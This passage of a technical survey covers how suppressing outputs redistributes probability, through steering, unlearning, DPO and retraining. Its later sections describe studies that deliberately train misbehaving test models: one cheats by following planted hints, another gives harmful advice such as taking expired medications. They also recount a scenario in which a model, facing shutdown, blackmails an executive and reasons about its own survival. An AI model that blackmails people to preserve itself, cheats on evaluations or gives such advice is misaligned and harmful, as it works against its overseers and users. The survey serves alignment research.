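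RePS does little to control redistribution. Its objective compares only the ordinary answer with the concept answer, so a vector can satisfy it while shifting the probability of any third answer. Wu and colleagues deliberately left out a term from an older method that keeps the steered model close to the original. They did so because answers about the Golden Gate Bridge are very unlikely in the original model, and staying close to it would limit the vector's effect. That makes sense for promoting a concept, but there is good reason to keep the term when suppressing one, since a model without the concept ought to resemble the original as closely as possible.

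The objective used to train an intervention can penalise changes to the rest of the distribution. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) tries to change the answer to "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy" by strengthening or weakening a few existing activations. Its objective rewards swapping the two tokens, penalises changes to all others, and favours interventions that alter few activations. On artificial tasks, this was about as effective as ordinary steering vectors. The method requires a specific replacement for every unwanted token, which is easy to name for countries but much harder for outdoor plans.

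### Which tokens gain when a concept is subtracted

When Guide Labs subtracted a publishing concept from its model Steerling-8B, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The model's design makes the cause unusually easy to see. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that the company first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. It then placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the step that computes the logits. The module represents each concept as a direction, and every logit is an exact sum of contributions, so a developer can see how much a given concept adds to a given token's logit.

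In an ordinary model, the layers after a steering vector can change its effect in complicated ways. Steerling-8B has no transformer layers after its concept module, so the exponential rule from the simplified theory applies directly. Subtracting a concept can therefore raise the probability of tokens negatively aligned with it, even if they make no sense as replacements.

Guide Labs' correction is a gate that restricts the subtraction to the concept's own tokens. In the earlier example, "hike", "read" and "fly" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and alignments of 2, 0 and −1. The simplest gate would keep the positive alignment and replace the negative one with zero.

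| Intervention | "hike" | "read" | "fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction, α = −1 | 0.074 | 0.329 | 0.597 |
| Gated subtraction, α = −1 | 0.119 | 0.528 | 0.352 |
| Plain subtraction, α = −3 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.930 |
| Gated subtraction, α = −3 | 0.002 | 0.599 | 0.399 |
| Conditional target | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

At the same strength, the gate lowers the probability of "hike" slightly less, because "fly" no longer gains enough probability to push "hike" down further. But the other two words keep their ratio of three to two, and a stronger push brings the result closer to the conditional target instead of further from it.

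This kind of gate is in effect a soft token ban that follows the concept, and it has the same limits with longer texts and near-synonyms. Steerling-8B also has a separate channel for information that its named concepts don't cover, and traces of the unwanted topic may remain there. The result comes from the model's developer, who designed the model for this sort of edit. Most models in use have no concept module for a gate to act on.

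### Promotion compared with suppression

If subtraction sends probability to unpredictable places, it may be better to promote something useful. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, examined this on a much smaller scale than a whole steering vector. Much of a transformer's calculation consists of multiplying a weight matrix W by an activation vector x, which can be written as a sum:

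Wx = x₁ · (column 1 of W) + x₂ · (column 2 of W) + …

Each column is a unit, and the matching number in x sets how strongly the unit contributes. An ordinary steering vector changes hundreds or thousands of these numbers at once.

Feng and colleagues tested single units in a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. In one part of layer 27 with 128 units, they steered every fourth unit separately. The unmodified model answered 70.52% of the questions correctly. Two established methods that steer all 128 units together reached 71.56% and 73.70%. Steering unit 84 alone reached 74.53%, while steering some other units made the model less accurate. Steering four helpful units together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it again. Unit 84's lead of less than one percentage point over the better established method is weak evidence,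 because picking the best of 32 units exaggerates its advantage. The evidence that some units help and others hurt is more convincing, because the same pattern appeared in other parts of the network.

Their explanation is that each unit favours its own set of output tokens. On a question whose answer was "yes", strengthening unit 84 made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, while strengthening unit 44 or unit 100 made irrelevant or wrong tokens more likely. When they increased the strength of a single unit to as much as 100,000, the output settled into a fixed distribution. The distributions for units 44 and 84 became increasingly different as they settled. This fits the theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that very strong steering makes the output depend only on the steering vector.

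The steering method AUSteer takes pairs of good and bad answers and calculates, for each unit, how often its activation is higher for the good answer. It selects the units with the most consistent differences, up to 100. It strengthens units that are usually more active in good answers, in proportion to their current activation, and weakens units that are usually more active in bad answers.

In their comparison, promoting useful units helped more than suppressing unhelpful ones. Their account of the units suggests that this is because strengthening a unit makes tokens that are known in advance more likely. Weakening a unit makes its tokens less likely, and the lost probability goes to whatever else was likely at that point, which may include other wrong answers.

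This difference exists only when there are more than two possible answers, because with two, any probability taken from "no" must go to "yes". Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.45 and irrelevant words have 0.10. Deleting "no" and rescaling the rest proportionally gives 0.82 to "yes" and 0.18 to the irrelevant words. A developer who only cares about accuracy should probably promote the right answer instead, but promotion won't preserve the model's relative probabilities for the remaining alternatives, because it deliberately favours one of them.

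### Steering away from stereotypes

Some bias benchmarks are useful here because they distinguish more than two kinds of continuation. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains test sentences about gender, profession, race and religion, each with three options. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) gives an example comparing girls with boys, in which "soft" is the stereotype, "determined" is the anti-stereotype and "fish" is the unrelated option. A model that picks words at random shows no preference for stereotypes but is useless, and the unrelated option reveals this because the model rates "fish" highly.

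Researchers usually build the steering vector from the first two kinds of continuation. *Investigating Bias Representations in LLMs via Activation*, for instance, averages the difference in activations between stereotyped prompts and matching anti-stereotyped ones. Subtracting this vector also pushes the model towards the anti-stereotype, as with the outdoor and stay-at-home prompts. Unrelated continuations appear in neither set of prompts, so the method does not determine how their probability changes.

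Steering a model towards the opposite of a biased continuation can go too far and produce a false statement. *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares outputs with and without steering. In a hiring scenario, the unsteered model chose "the Christian candidate", while the steered model based the decision on merit. In a legal case, the unsteered output reinforced an ethnic bias. Steering removed the bias, but the model then stated that the person had no involvement at all, although the evidence in the prompt suggested otherwise.

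Most studies report only an overall score. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight vectors for biases related to traits such as age, gender and race, and tuned them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Average scores improved by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on the CLEAR-Bias benchmark and 1% on StereoSet. The much smaller improvement on StereoSet suggests that part of the gain was specific to BBQ.

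In many BBQ questions, the text doesn't reveal who did something, so the right answer is that one can't tell. A model steered with a vector that made it less decisive in general would score well on those questions, even if the vector didn't affect any stereotype. Suppression can have this effect. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered small models away from relying on the text they were given. For one model trained with DPO, 41% of answers were indecisive under suppression, compared with 27%, so some of the freed probability had apparently gone to such answers.

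### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

In the 2025 workshop paper *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues studied which outputs lose probability when a model is steered against bias. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. They conclude that overall scores hide such side effects, and propose judging interventions by their fidelity, the degree to which they have the intended effect.

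How closely this tests redistribution depends on what "unrelated outputs" means. If they are continuations like "fish" on the same prompts as the stereotypes, the vector took probability from the wrong category, and the finding is about redistribution. If they are answers to other prompts, the finding is about specificity. The paper's abstract mentions both unrelated behaviours and unrelated outputs, so either reading is possible. It also gives the direction of the two results but not their size.

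An overall score could hide the first kind of failure. StereoSet's combined score is the share of tests in which the model prefers a related option to the unrelated one, multiplied by a fairness factor. This factor is 1 if the model picks the stereotype over the anti-stereotype exactly half the time, and 0 if it always or never does. The table illustrates the problem by applying the same formula to invented probabilities for three categories.

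| Outcome | Stereotype | Anti-stereotype | Unrelated | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Stereotypes suppressed | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated outputs suppressed | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.72 |

In both steered cases, the remaining categories gain probability proportionally, and the combined score rises from 0.60 to 0.72. Stereotypes become rarer in the first case but more common in the second, where they rise from 50% to 60% and the score improves only because the model has stopped producing nonsense. A researcher who saw only the score would report the same success in both cases. Publishing the three probabilities would show the difference.

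Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning that activations for different texts point in similar directions instead of spreading out evenly. Different behaviours then overlap inside the model, so a vector meant for one also affects the others.

Under the exponential rule, overlap could produce the result. Stereotypes again start at 50%, anti-stereotypes at 30% and unrelated outputs at 20%, and the vector is subtracted at a strength of −1. If the vector's alignment is 1 with stereotypes, −1 with anti-stereotypes and 0 with unrelated outputs, stereotypes fall to 15%, anti-stereotypes rise to 68% and unrelated outputs fall slightly to 17%. This is roughly the intended effect, though it overshoots. If the three alignments are instead 1, 0.8 and 2, the vector overlaps with everything, and most of all with the unrelated outputs. Unrelated outputs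 then fall to 8%, and stereotypes rise to 53% even though the vector still aligns with them. A category loses probability only if its multiplier is below the average multiplier, weighted by the original probabilities. Here the multiplier for stereotypes is 0.37, and the average is 0.35.

The hypothesis is plausible, but a gap between the two kinds of model could also have a simpler explanation. Developers often fine-tune models partly to stop them from producing offensive text. If stereotypes have only 4% of the probability after fine-tuning and unrelated outputs have 20%, a vector that halves both removes two percentage points from the stereotypes and ten from the unrelated outputs. Steering would then "mainly" suppress unrelated outputs because they had more probability to begin with. Comparing the fraction of probability that each loses would separate the two explanations, since the anisotropy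 hypothesis predicts a larger fractional loss for unrelated outputs and the simpler explanation doesn't.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* offers some support for the idea of overlap. It studies refusals, attempts to get around them, and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter the user) in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These behaviours share internal representations, and intervening on one changes the others, though the effect of one behaviour on another can be stronger than the reverse. All of the models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the result leaves open whether that training caused the overlap.

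### Comparison with arbitrary vectors

A fall in a bias score may also depend little on which steering vector is used. *CogBias* (2026) studied cognitive biases, such as errors of judgement, in a Llama and a Qwen model. It sorted the biases into four families, made a steering vector for each, and applied every vector to all four. A vector lowered the bias score by 0.14 on average for the family it was made for and by 0.13 for the others.

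The paper also tested directions at right angles to the learned ones, and their effects didn't differ statistically significantly from those of the learned vectors for any family in either model. It concludes that any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the scores. It still reports a consistent advantage for the learned vectors, but only 1.6% more bias reduction overall.

The experiments on context grounding include a similar comparison, measured in KL divergence. At a steering strength of 20, the learned vector moved the next-token distribution by 0.076 and a random vector of matching size moved it by 0.041. At a strength of 40, the figures were 0.303 and 0.181. The random vector therefore moved the output more than half as far as the learned one. Such a disturbance may make any continuation that relies on an easily disrupted chain of steps rarer, whether it is a stereotype, a bias or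 the right answer. To show that a steering vector suppresses an unwanted category, researchers need to find that the category falls further than it does under a random vector of the same length.

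## Experiments that retrain the model

Retraining changes the model's weights, so the developer no longer needs a list of banned words, an instruction or a steering vector each time the model runs. Where the freed probability goes depends on the training objective. Some objectives only penalise the unwanted response, while others define a complete target distribution for the model to match. Researchers have measured redistribution directly only for penalties, and the results are mostly bad. In experiments with target distributions, they have measured forgetting and retained ability instead. Other experiments test whether suppression survives further training, and give only indirect evidence about what replaced the unwanted answers.

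### Penalties without a destination

In 2019, Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. It combines ordinary training on human text with a penalty of −log(1 − p(k)) for each unwanted token k, such as a word that has already appeared in the passage. The penalty approaches zero as p(k) does.

One step against this penalty lowers the unwanted logit by η·p(k) and raises every other logit by

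η · p(k) · p(i) / (1 − p(k))

The reversed training step behind the squeezing effect lowers the unwanted logit by η(1 − p(k)) and raises each of the others by η·p(i). Unlikelihood training raises the other logits in the same proportion to the fall, so with small steps both methods take the model through the same series of distributions, at different speeds. In the weekend example, by the time either method has cut outdoor plans to 4%, staying home has about 77% of the probability, compared with 58% under proportional sharing. But unlikelihood training has almost stopped by then, because its steps have shrunk to about 1/24 the size of the reversed ones. This slowdown limits the squeezing, and the ordinary training on human text helps to keep the rest of the distribution in place.

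Paech and colleagues compared their method for removing stock phrases with DPO, which also pushes down the probability of a rejected response. DPO's loss depends only on how much the probability of a chosen response has grown relative to that of the rejected one, and it has no term for any other response. The loss still falls if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely.

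### What happened to the other responses

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the probabilities of many responses during this kind of training. They drew 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets and trained Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the chosen responses, then trained them with DPO. After every 25 updates, they measured the log probabilities of several types of response to 500 of the questions. These included responses that never appeared in the training data, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses, and random English sentences.

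The log probability of a long text is a large negative number. For example, a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.37 each have a combined log probability of about −100. In the imitation stage, the average log probability of the chosen responses rose from −130 to −90. Chosen responses to other training questions also became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be why some models answer one question with facts that belong to another.

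During DPO, the rejected responses became much less likely, as intended, but the chosen responses and the rephrasings of both also lost probability. None of the responses the researchers tracked gained any, so the freed probability had to have gone elsewhere. To find it, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in each chosen response, given the text up to that point, and added up the log probabilities of these tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, a larger increase than the chosen responses' log probability had shown during imitation.

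This is good evidence for the squeezing effect in real models, because the freed probability went to tokens that were already the most likely. The datasets probably made the effect stronger. Other models or people had written the responses, so even the rejected ones were often unlikely under the trained model, and the theory predicts the most squeezing when training pushes down an already improbable response. Pushing down samples from the model itself should cause less squeezing. However, the measurement follows the top tokens along a fixed text, so it can't show which complete answers the model would write. Ren and Sutherland think the sharper distributions may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after such training.

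To remedy this, they trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well before starting DPO. This makes the unwanted responses more likely at first, so DPO is no longer lowering the probability of responses that are already improbable. Other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top tokens gained it more slowly. Before DPO, ChatGPT chose the remedied model's answers over the standard model's in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose them in 69% and Claude in 60%. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

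### Weakening the penalty on unlikely responses

The remedy did less well in a later comparison. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested it on the smallest Pythia model alongside their own method, which reduces the push against a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. They multiply the rejected term in the DPO loss by a gate,

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where σ is the logistic function and s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. With s at 0.20 the gate is 0.99, so training is almost the same as ordinary DPO. At 0.10 the gate is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. A second version replaces the mean with the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and uses a threshold of 0.005. Its gate never falls below 0.44, so for responses with several very unlikely tokens it roughly halves the push.

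The table shows changes in average log probability relative to the model before DPO. The column for rejected responses is calculated from the published changes in the chosen responses and in the gap between the two. Cal-DPO is an existing variant that pulls the training scores towards a fixed value, which keeps the gap from growing without limit.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
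| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Imitate both responses, then DPO | −12.20 | −21.06 | −20.27 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| DPO with gate on the mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| DPO with gate on the 10th percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Training the model to imitate both the chosen and rejected responses first reduced the damage to unrelated responses, but the log probability of the chosen responses fell as far as before. Both gates and Cal-DPO reversed that fall, so a gate isn't the only way to prevent it. Under plain DPO, the log probability of the model's most likely response rose by 5.85, while all three groups in the table fell.

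The gated versions also suppress the rejected response less. A fall of 7.31 in log probability makes it about 1,500 times less likely, compared with roughly 300 billion times under plain DPO. The smaller factor would be enough for most purposes. If every response in a category with half the probability fell that far and the rest kept their level, the category would end up below 0.1%. The figures for unrelated responses measure how much the shape of the distribution changed, not how much probability moved. A particular long text may start with a log probability of −150, so a further fall of 27 frees almost no probability.

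The same problem may limit reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026, *SPS*) argue that penalties on failed attempts at maths problems squeeze probability towards the method the model already favours. They alternate ordinary reinforcement learning with phases in which the model imitates its own earlier attempts, mainly the less likely ones. Trained this way, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 63.3% of the problems in a competition benchmark when given 128 attempts at each, 10 percentage points more than with ordinary training. This result fits their explanation but doesn't show which methods gained probability, because it only counts solved problems.

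### Training towards a filtered model

An alternative is to specify the whole distribution the model should have. In 2021, Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman did this for language models using distributional policy gradients. The target can be the original model with unwanted texts filtered out, which is the conditional target r for whole texts. It can also make some kind of text more or less common without removing it. One of their experiments with GPT-2 aimed for equal numbers of men and women in generated biographies.

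Training minimises KL(r‖π), where r is the target distribution and π is the model being trained. Because the program cannot sample from r directly, it trains π to imitate texts drawn from another model, q, and multiplies the training signal from each text y by r(y)/q(y). At the start, q is the original model, so unwanted texts get a weight of zero and all others get the same positive weight. Training then amounts to imitating the permitted part of the original model's output. Later, the program replaces q with the current model whenever the current model is closer to r.

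These weights correct a lopsided redistribution. Suppose the weekend model has drifted to 80% staying home, 15% travel and 5% other plans, against a target of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each "home" answer then gets a weight of 0.75 and each of the others a weight of 2, and training moves the probabilities back toward the target. A penalty on outdoor plans would not correct the drift, because the drifted model already proposes no outdoor plans.

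For a single token, a step towards the target changes each logit by η(r(i) − p(i)). The first step is the same as the unlikelihood step. Later steps differ because training towards the target raises the logit of "home" by less as the word's probability approaches 0.60, and lowers it above 0.60. The table compares the two methods when the probability of outdoor plans has fallen to about 4%.

| Training | Outdoor plans | Staying home | Travel | Other plans |
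|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Fixed target | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Conditional target | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

As before, this assumes each logit can move independently. A real model may be unable to match the target on one prompt without changing its answers to others. Like rejection sampling, the method also takes a lot of compute when the unwanted category is very likely.

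### Removing source code from a model

Jiang, Dong and colleagues applied a token-by-token version of this idea to programming. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025), they wanted models to stop reproducing copyrighted files, insecure code and outdated functions, yet still write working programs. For every position in the code they want to remove, their method, PROD, builds a target distribution:

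1. It gives the model the code up to that position and records the probabilities for the next token.
2. It bans the actual next token, which gives the conditional target for that position.
3. It keeps only the most likely remaining tokens, as many as it takes to reach 80% of the probability, and rescales them.
4. It trains the model to match the result.

The third step, the cut, departs from the conditional target. In the weekend example, home and travel together reach 80% once outdoor plans are gone, so the cut removes other plans and leaves home at 67% and travel at 33%. Jiang and colleagues included the cut because deleting a likely token also raises the probability of thousands of very unlikely ones, and a single wrong token can break a program. In their tests, training without the cut gave the worst results, and a cut at 80% gave the best. Strict proportional sharing may therefore be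 the wrong goal for single tokens, at least for code.

PROD takes its targets from the original model and keeps them fixed during training. When the researchers instead rebuilt the targets from the changing model, its output tended to collapse into the most frequent token. This is unsurprising given the algebra for single tokens, because a target rebuilt at each step is the current distribution without the unwanted token. Every step is then an unlikelihood step, and nothing corrects the drift towards the most likely alternative. Each rebuilding would also remove more of the distribution's tail.

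Most experiments used CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters. Forgetting scores for copyrighted code were based on how little the model's output resembled the original file. HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, measured how much programming ability remained. Four existing methods, including DPO and plain reversed training, scored about 90% on forgetting but lost more than 60% of the model's programming ability. In the examples, some of the probability went to refusals to write code, strings of line breaks and programs with broken syntax.

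PROD kept considerably more ability than the other methods at the same level of forgetting, on CodeLlama and three other models. When the researchers prompted the models with the opening of a file they were supposed to have forgotten, PROD's continuations were also less similar to the real file, scoring about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.3 for the other methods. This test included only models that kept at least 60% of their original programming ability, so the low score doesn't simply come from a broken model.

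Forgetting copyrighted files was the hardest task, and Jiang and colleagues found that the model lost more ability when the code to be forgotten was longer. Part of the reason may be that PROD removes the actual next token from the training target at every position in a file. If the syntax requires that token, as it might a closing bracket, every alternative is wrong, and PROD trains the model to write one of them.

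For outdated functions, the score measured how often the model wrote exactly the valid function for a given version of a library. This comes closest to measuring what replaced the removed code, and PROD's lead was smallest here. To compare methods, the researchers calculated how often each one did at least as well as a rival on both forgetting and ability, and better on one of them. PROD scored 0.58 on outdated functions, compared with 0.52 for the best rival. The corresponding scores were 0.70 and 0.25 on insecure code, and 0.42 and 0.15 on copyrighted code.

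None of these results shows whether the surviving tokens kept their proportions. In the main comparison, the models always wrote their most likely token, so a model with 50% of its probability on the leading alternative would have produced the same program as one with 99%. PROD has a precise target for redistributing probability, but the published tests measure suppression and retained ability, not whether the model met that target.

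### Suppression after further training

Developers often train a model again after removing an unwanted behaviour, and users do the same with models whose weights are public. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested whether the removal lasts. They first made two kinds of test model that misbehave on purpose:

- The cheating model answers multiple-choice questions. If the prompt contains a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a note that a senior researcher has confirmed it, the model usually picks that option.
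- The harmful model learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. This made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a known effect of such training. Told that the user is bored, for instance, it suggested taking expired medications.

The researchers trained OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat. To measure cheating, they took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint, and counted how often it switched to a wrong option when they added a hint pointing to that option. GPT-OSS switched 26% of the time before this training and 70% after it.

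The researchers then tried several ways to remove the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate good answers to hinted questions. A second version gave the model the beginning of a cheating answer and trained it to imitate a correction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write several answers to each question, then made those with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Their own method, PEARL, modifies GRPO by starting some attempts with part of an old cheating answer. The model has to continue from there, and only the continuation counts for training. This gives the model practice at recovering from bad starts, which it would rarely get after ordinary training has made such starts uncommon.

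The table shows how often GPT-OSS cheated after each treatment, and again after further training on either the original cheating examples or unrelated maths and programming solutions.

| Treatment | Straight after | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Imitating corrections | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
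| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The examples unrelated to hints still roughly doubled the rate of cheating, so a low rate straight after treatment is weak evidence of how the model will behave after later updates. PEARL lasted best on GPT-OSS, but on the smaller Qwen model plain supervised fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 cheating examples. He and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour being narrow, which lets supervised examples target the hints directly.

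The differences were larger for the harmful model. Before treatment, the judge, GPT-4o mini, rated 29.5% of its answers harmful. The treatments could not target a particular trigger, so they used general safety examples. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after further training on 18,000 examples of insecure code (the same 6,000 repeated three times). PEARL lowered the rate to 1.0%, and it rose to 1.7% after the same training. Training on unrelated solutions did not bring the behaviour back under any method tested.

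PEARL sampled up to three times as many answers as GRPO, which might have explained its advantage. When both sampled the same number of answers per prompt, the rate after 18,000 examples was 1.5% for GRPO and 0.1% for PEARL. Other language models used as judges also ranked PEARL first.

### What replaced the suppressed answers

The study measures suppression, but its accuracy figures also indicate where some of the probability went. On GPT-OSS, the cheating model answered 14% of the hinted questions correctly. PEARL raised this to 55%, close to the 59% achieved without hints, so much of the freed probability must have gone to the right answers.

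Reversed training on the cheating examples cut the Qwen model's rate of cheating to 0.6%. But the model also answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, compared with 39.5% of the same questions without hints. On at least 97% of the questions it could solve without a hint, the model gave neither the planted answer nor the right one when the hint was present, so it must have chosen another wrong option or written something without a readable answer. This method had the lowest rate of cheating of all the methods, so a researcher who looked only at that rate would have picked it as the best treatment.

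Scoring attempts can also shift probability to arbitrary wrong answers. GRPO scored a correct answer 1, the planted answer −1 and any other answer −0.2. Suppose three of four attempts choose the planted answer and the fourth makes a different mistake. The average score is −0.8, so the different mistake is above average and training makes it more likely. PEARL avoids this by leaving such answers out of the calculation, so it rewards the correct answer rather than any answer that differs from the planted one.

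For the harmful model, counting harmful answers doesn't distinguish good answers from refusals or irrelevant program code. The judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values, and only scores below 30 counted as harmful. Refusals got a fixed 80 and irrelevant code a fixed 50, so a model that refused every request would have no answers counted as harmful. PEARL's average score was 88.8, which refusals alone could not produce. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 81.1, so more of its answers could have been refusals.

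### Whether the reasoning still heads for the suppressed answer

A model that reasons in writing before it answers could stop giving the planted option as its answer while its reasoning still leads to that option. He and colleagues checked for this with 30 hinted questions. They removed the final answer from each response and asked GPT-4o mini which option the reasoning led to. Before treatment, the reasoning led to the planted option in 33% of responses with a correct final answer. After treatment, the figure was at most 7% for every method and about zero for PEARL.

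The comparison uses very few responses. Before treatment, GPT-OSS answered 14% of hinted questions correctly and Qwen about 10%. At those rates, 30 questions should yield three or four correct responses, so 33% could mean one out of three. After treatment, about half the answers were correct, so 7% could mean one out of fifteen. With counts this small, the difference could easily be chance. The judge also classified the reasoning in responses with a wrong final answer, but the 33% and 7% figures don't include those responses.

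## Experiments that remove steps from written reasoning

He and colleagues checked where their retrained models' reasoning was heading, but they didn't edit that reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its working, the chain of thought, before it answers, so researchers can delete a sentence from the working, let the model carry on from that point and see whether the answer changes. This is harder than it looks, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later.

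Suppose a model makes a bad decision in 80% of attempts when its reasoning contains a certain idea, and in 20% when the idea is absent. A researcher deletes the sentence that states the idea, but the model restates it in nine out of ten new attempts, so the rate of bad decisions falls only to 74%. The researcher would conclude that the idea hardly matters, although preventing the model from restating it would have cut the rate by 60 percentage points.

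### Resampling until the idea is gone

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by deleting the idea repeatedly until it stops coming back:

1. They cut the chain just before a chosen sentence and have the model write a new continuation.
2. They search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the match is close enough, they cut the text again at that sentence and generate from there.
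4. They stop when no close match appears. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience.

The idea's effect is measured by the KL divergence between the distribution of final outcomes when the original sentence is present and the distribution from continuations in which the idea never returns.

Macar and colleagues' main case is a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is hiding an affair. In some attempts, the model ends by threatening to expose him. The researchers took 20 reasoning chains that ended this way from each of four open reasoning models and generated 100 new continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

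Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to eliminate, disappearing after about one to four rounds in all four models. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the probability of blackmail were 50% to begin with, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of 100 attempts. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had a larger effect, though all types of sentence looked about equally important when measured by a single deletion.

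The result for plans follows partly from the method. A chain in which no sentence resembles a plan to threaten Kyle can hardly end in a threat to Kyle, so selecting such chains largely selects harmless outcomes. The result for self-preservation is more informative, since a model could blackmail Kyle without mentioning its own survival.

The result is still weak evidence about the model's motives. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and that instruction stays in the prompt after every deletion. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding. They don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role, because a model's internal calculations may differ from what it writes.

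The procedure also has the same weakness as a token-by-token ban. When the idea returns, the program keeps everything before it and rewrites only what follows, so texts that were already likely to lead to the idea remain overrepresented. Starting again from the original cut each time would give the exact conditional distribution, but removing a persistent idea would take many more attempts, and the method already requires at least 5,000 continuations for a chain of 50 sentences. KL divergence measures only how much the distribution changed, so the published figures don't show whether the probability lost by blackmail went to polite appeals or veiled threats.

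### Sentences from outside the chain

Earlier researchers often edited the reasoning by hand, such as by inserting a sentence of doubt. Macar and colleagues tested whether such edits work. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, including doubts, ethical concerns and suggestions to pause. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' reasoning, or taken from another attempt by the same model. For comparison, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the same point and picked those with the intended meaning.

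The sentences from outside changed the final rate of blackmail very little, and not always in the same direction. The sentences sampled on the spot had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

A model computes the same activations from the same text no matter who wrote it, so the difference in effect must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan just before it, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere and is easy to ignore. Fit depends on more than probability. Macar and colleagues also let an automated agent construct sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, and these still worked less well than sampled ones.

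The immediate effects were more alike than the final ones. In the blackmail scenario, the next few words did not reflect 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of sampled ones, but similar shares changed the plan (64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of sampled ones). Many of the handwritten sentences apparently diverted the reasoning only briefly.

In mathematics, by contrast, the model ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of sampled ones, and handwritten sentences changed the plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. A handwritten edit that fails to change the decision is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence on it, though how weak depends on the task.

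### Most steps are dispensable

Deleting a step can also have no effect because other steps make it unnecessary. If a chain calculates the same number twice, only removing both calculations would change the answer.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, measured how common this is in five models' solutions to mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with reasoning and usually failed without it. They removed any step that gave away the answer by itself, and everything after the point where the reasoning was sufficient. They then deleted steps one by one, keeping each deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained reasonably probable.

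On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough, depending on the model and the set of problems. These percentages exclude the text after the cut, such as checks of a finished answer, so an even smaller share of the full chain is necessary. A step chosen at random is therefore probably unnecessary.

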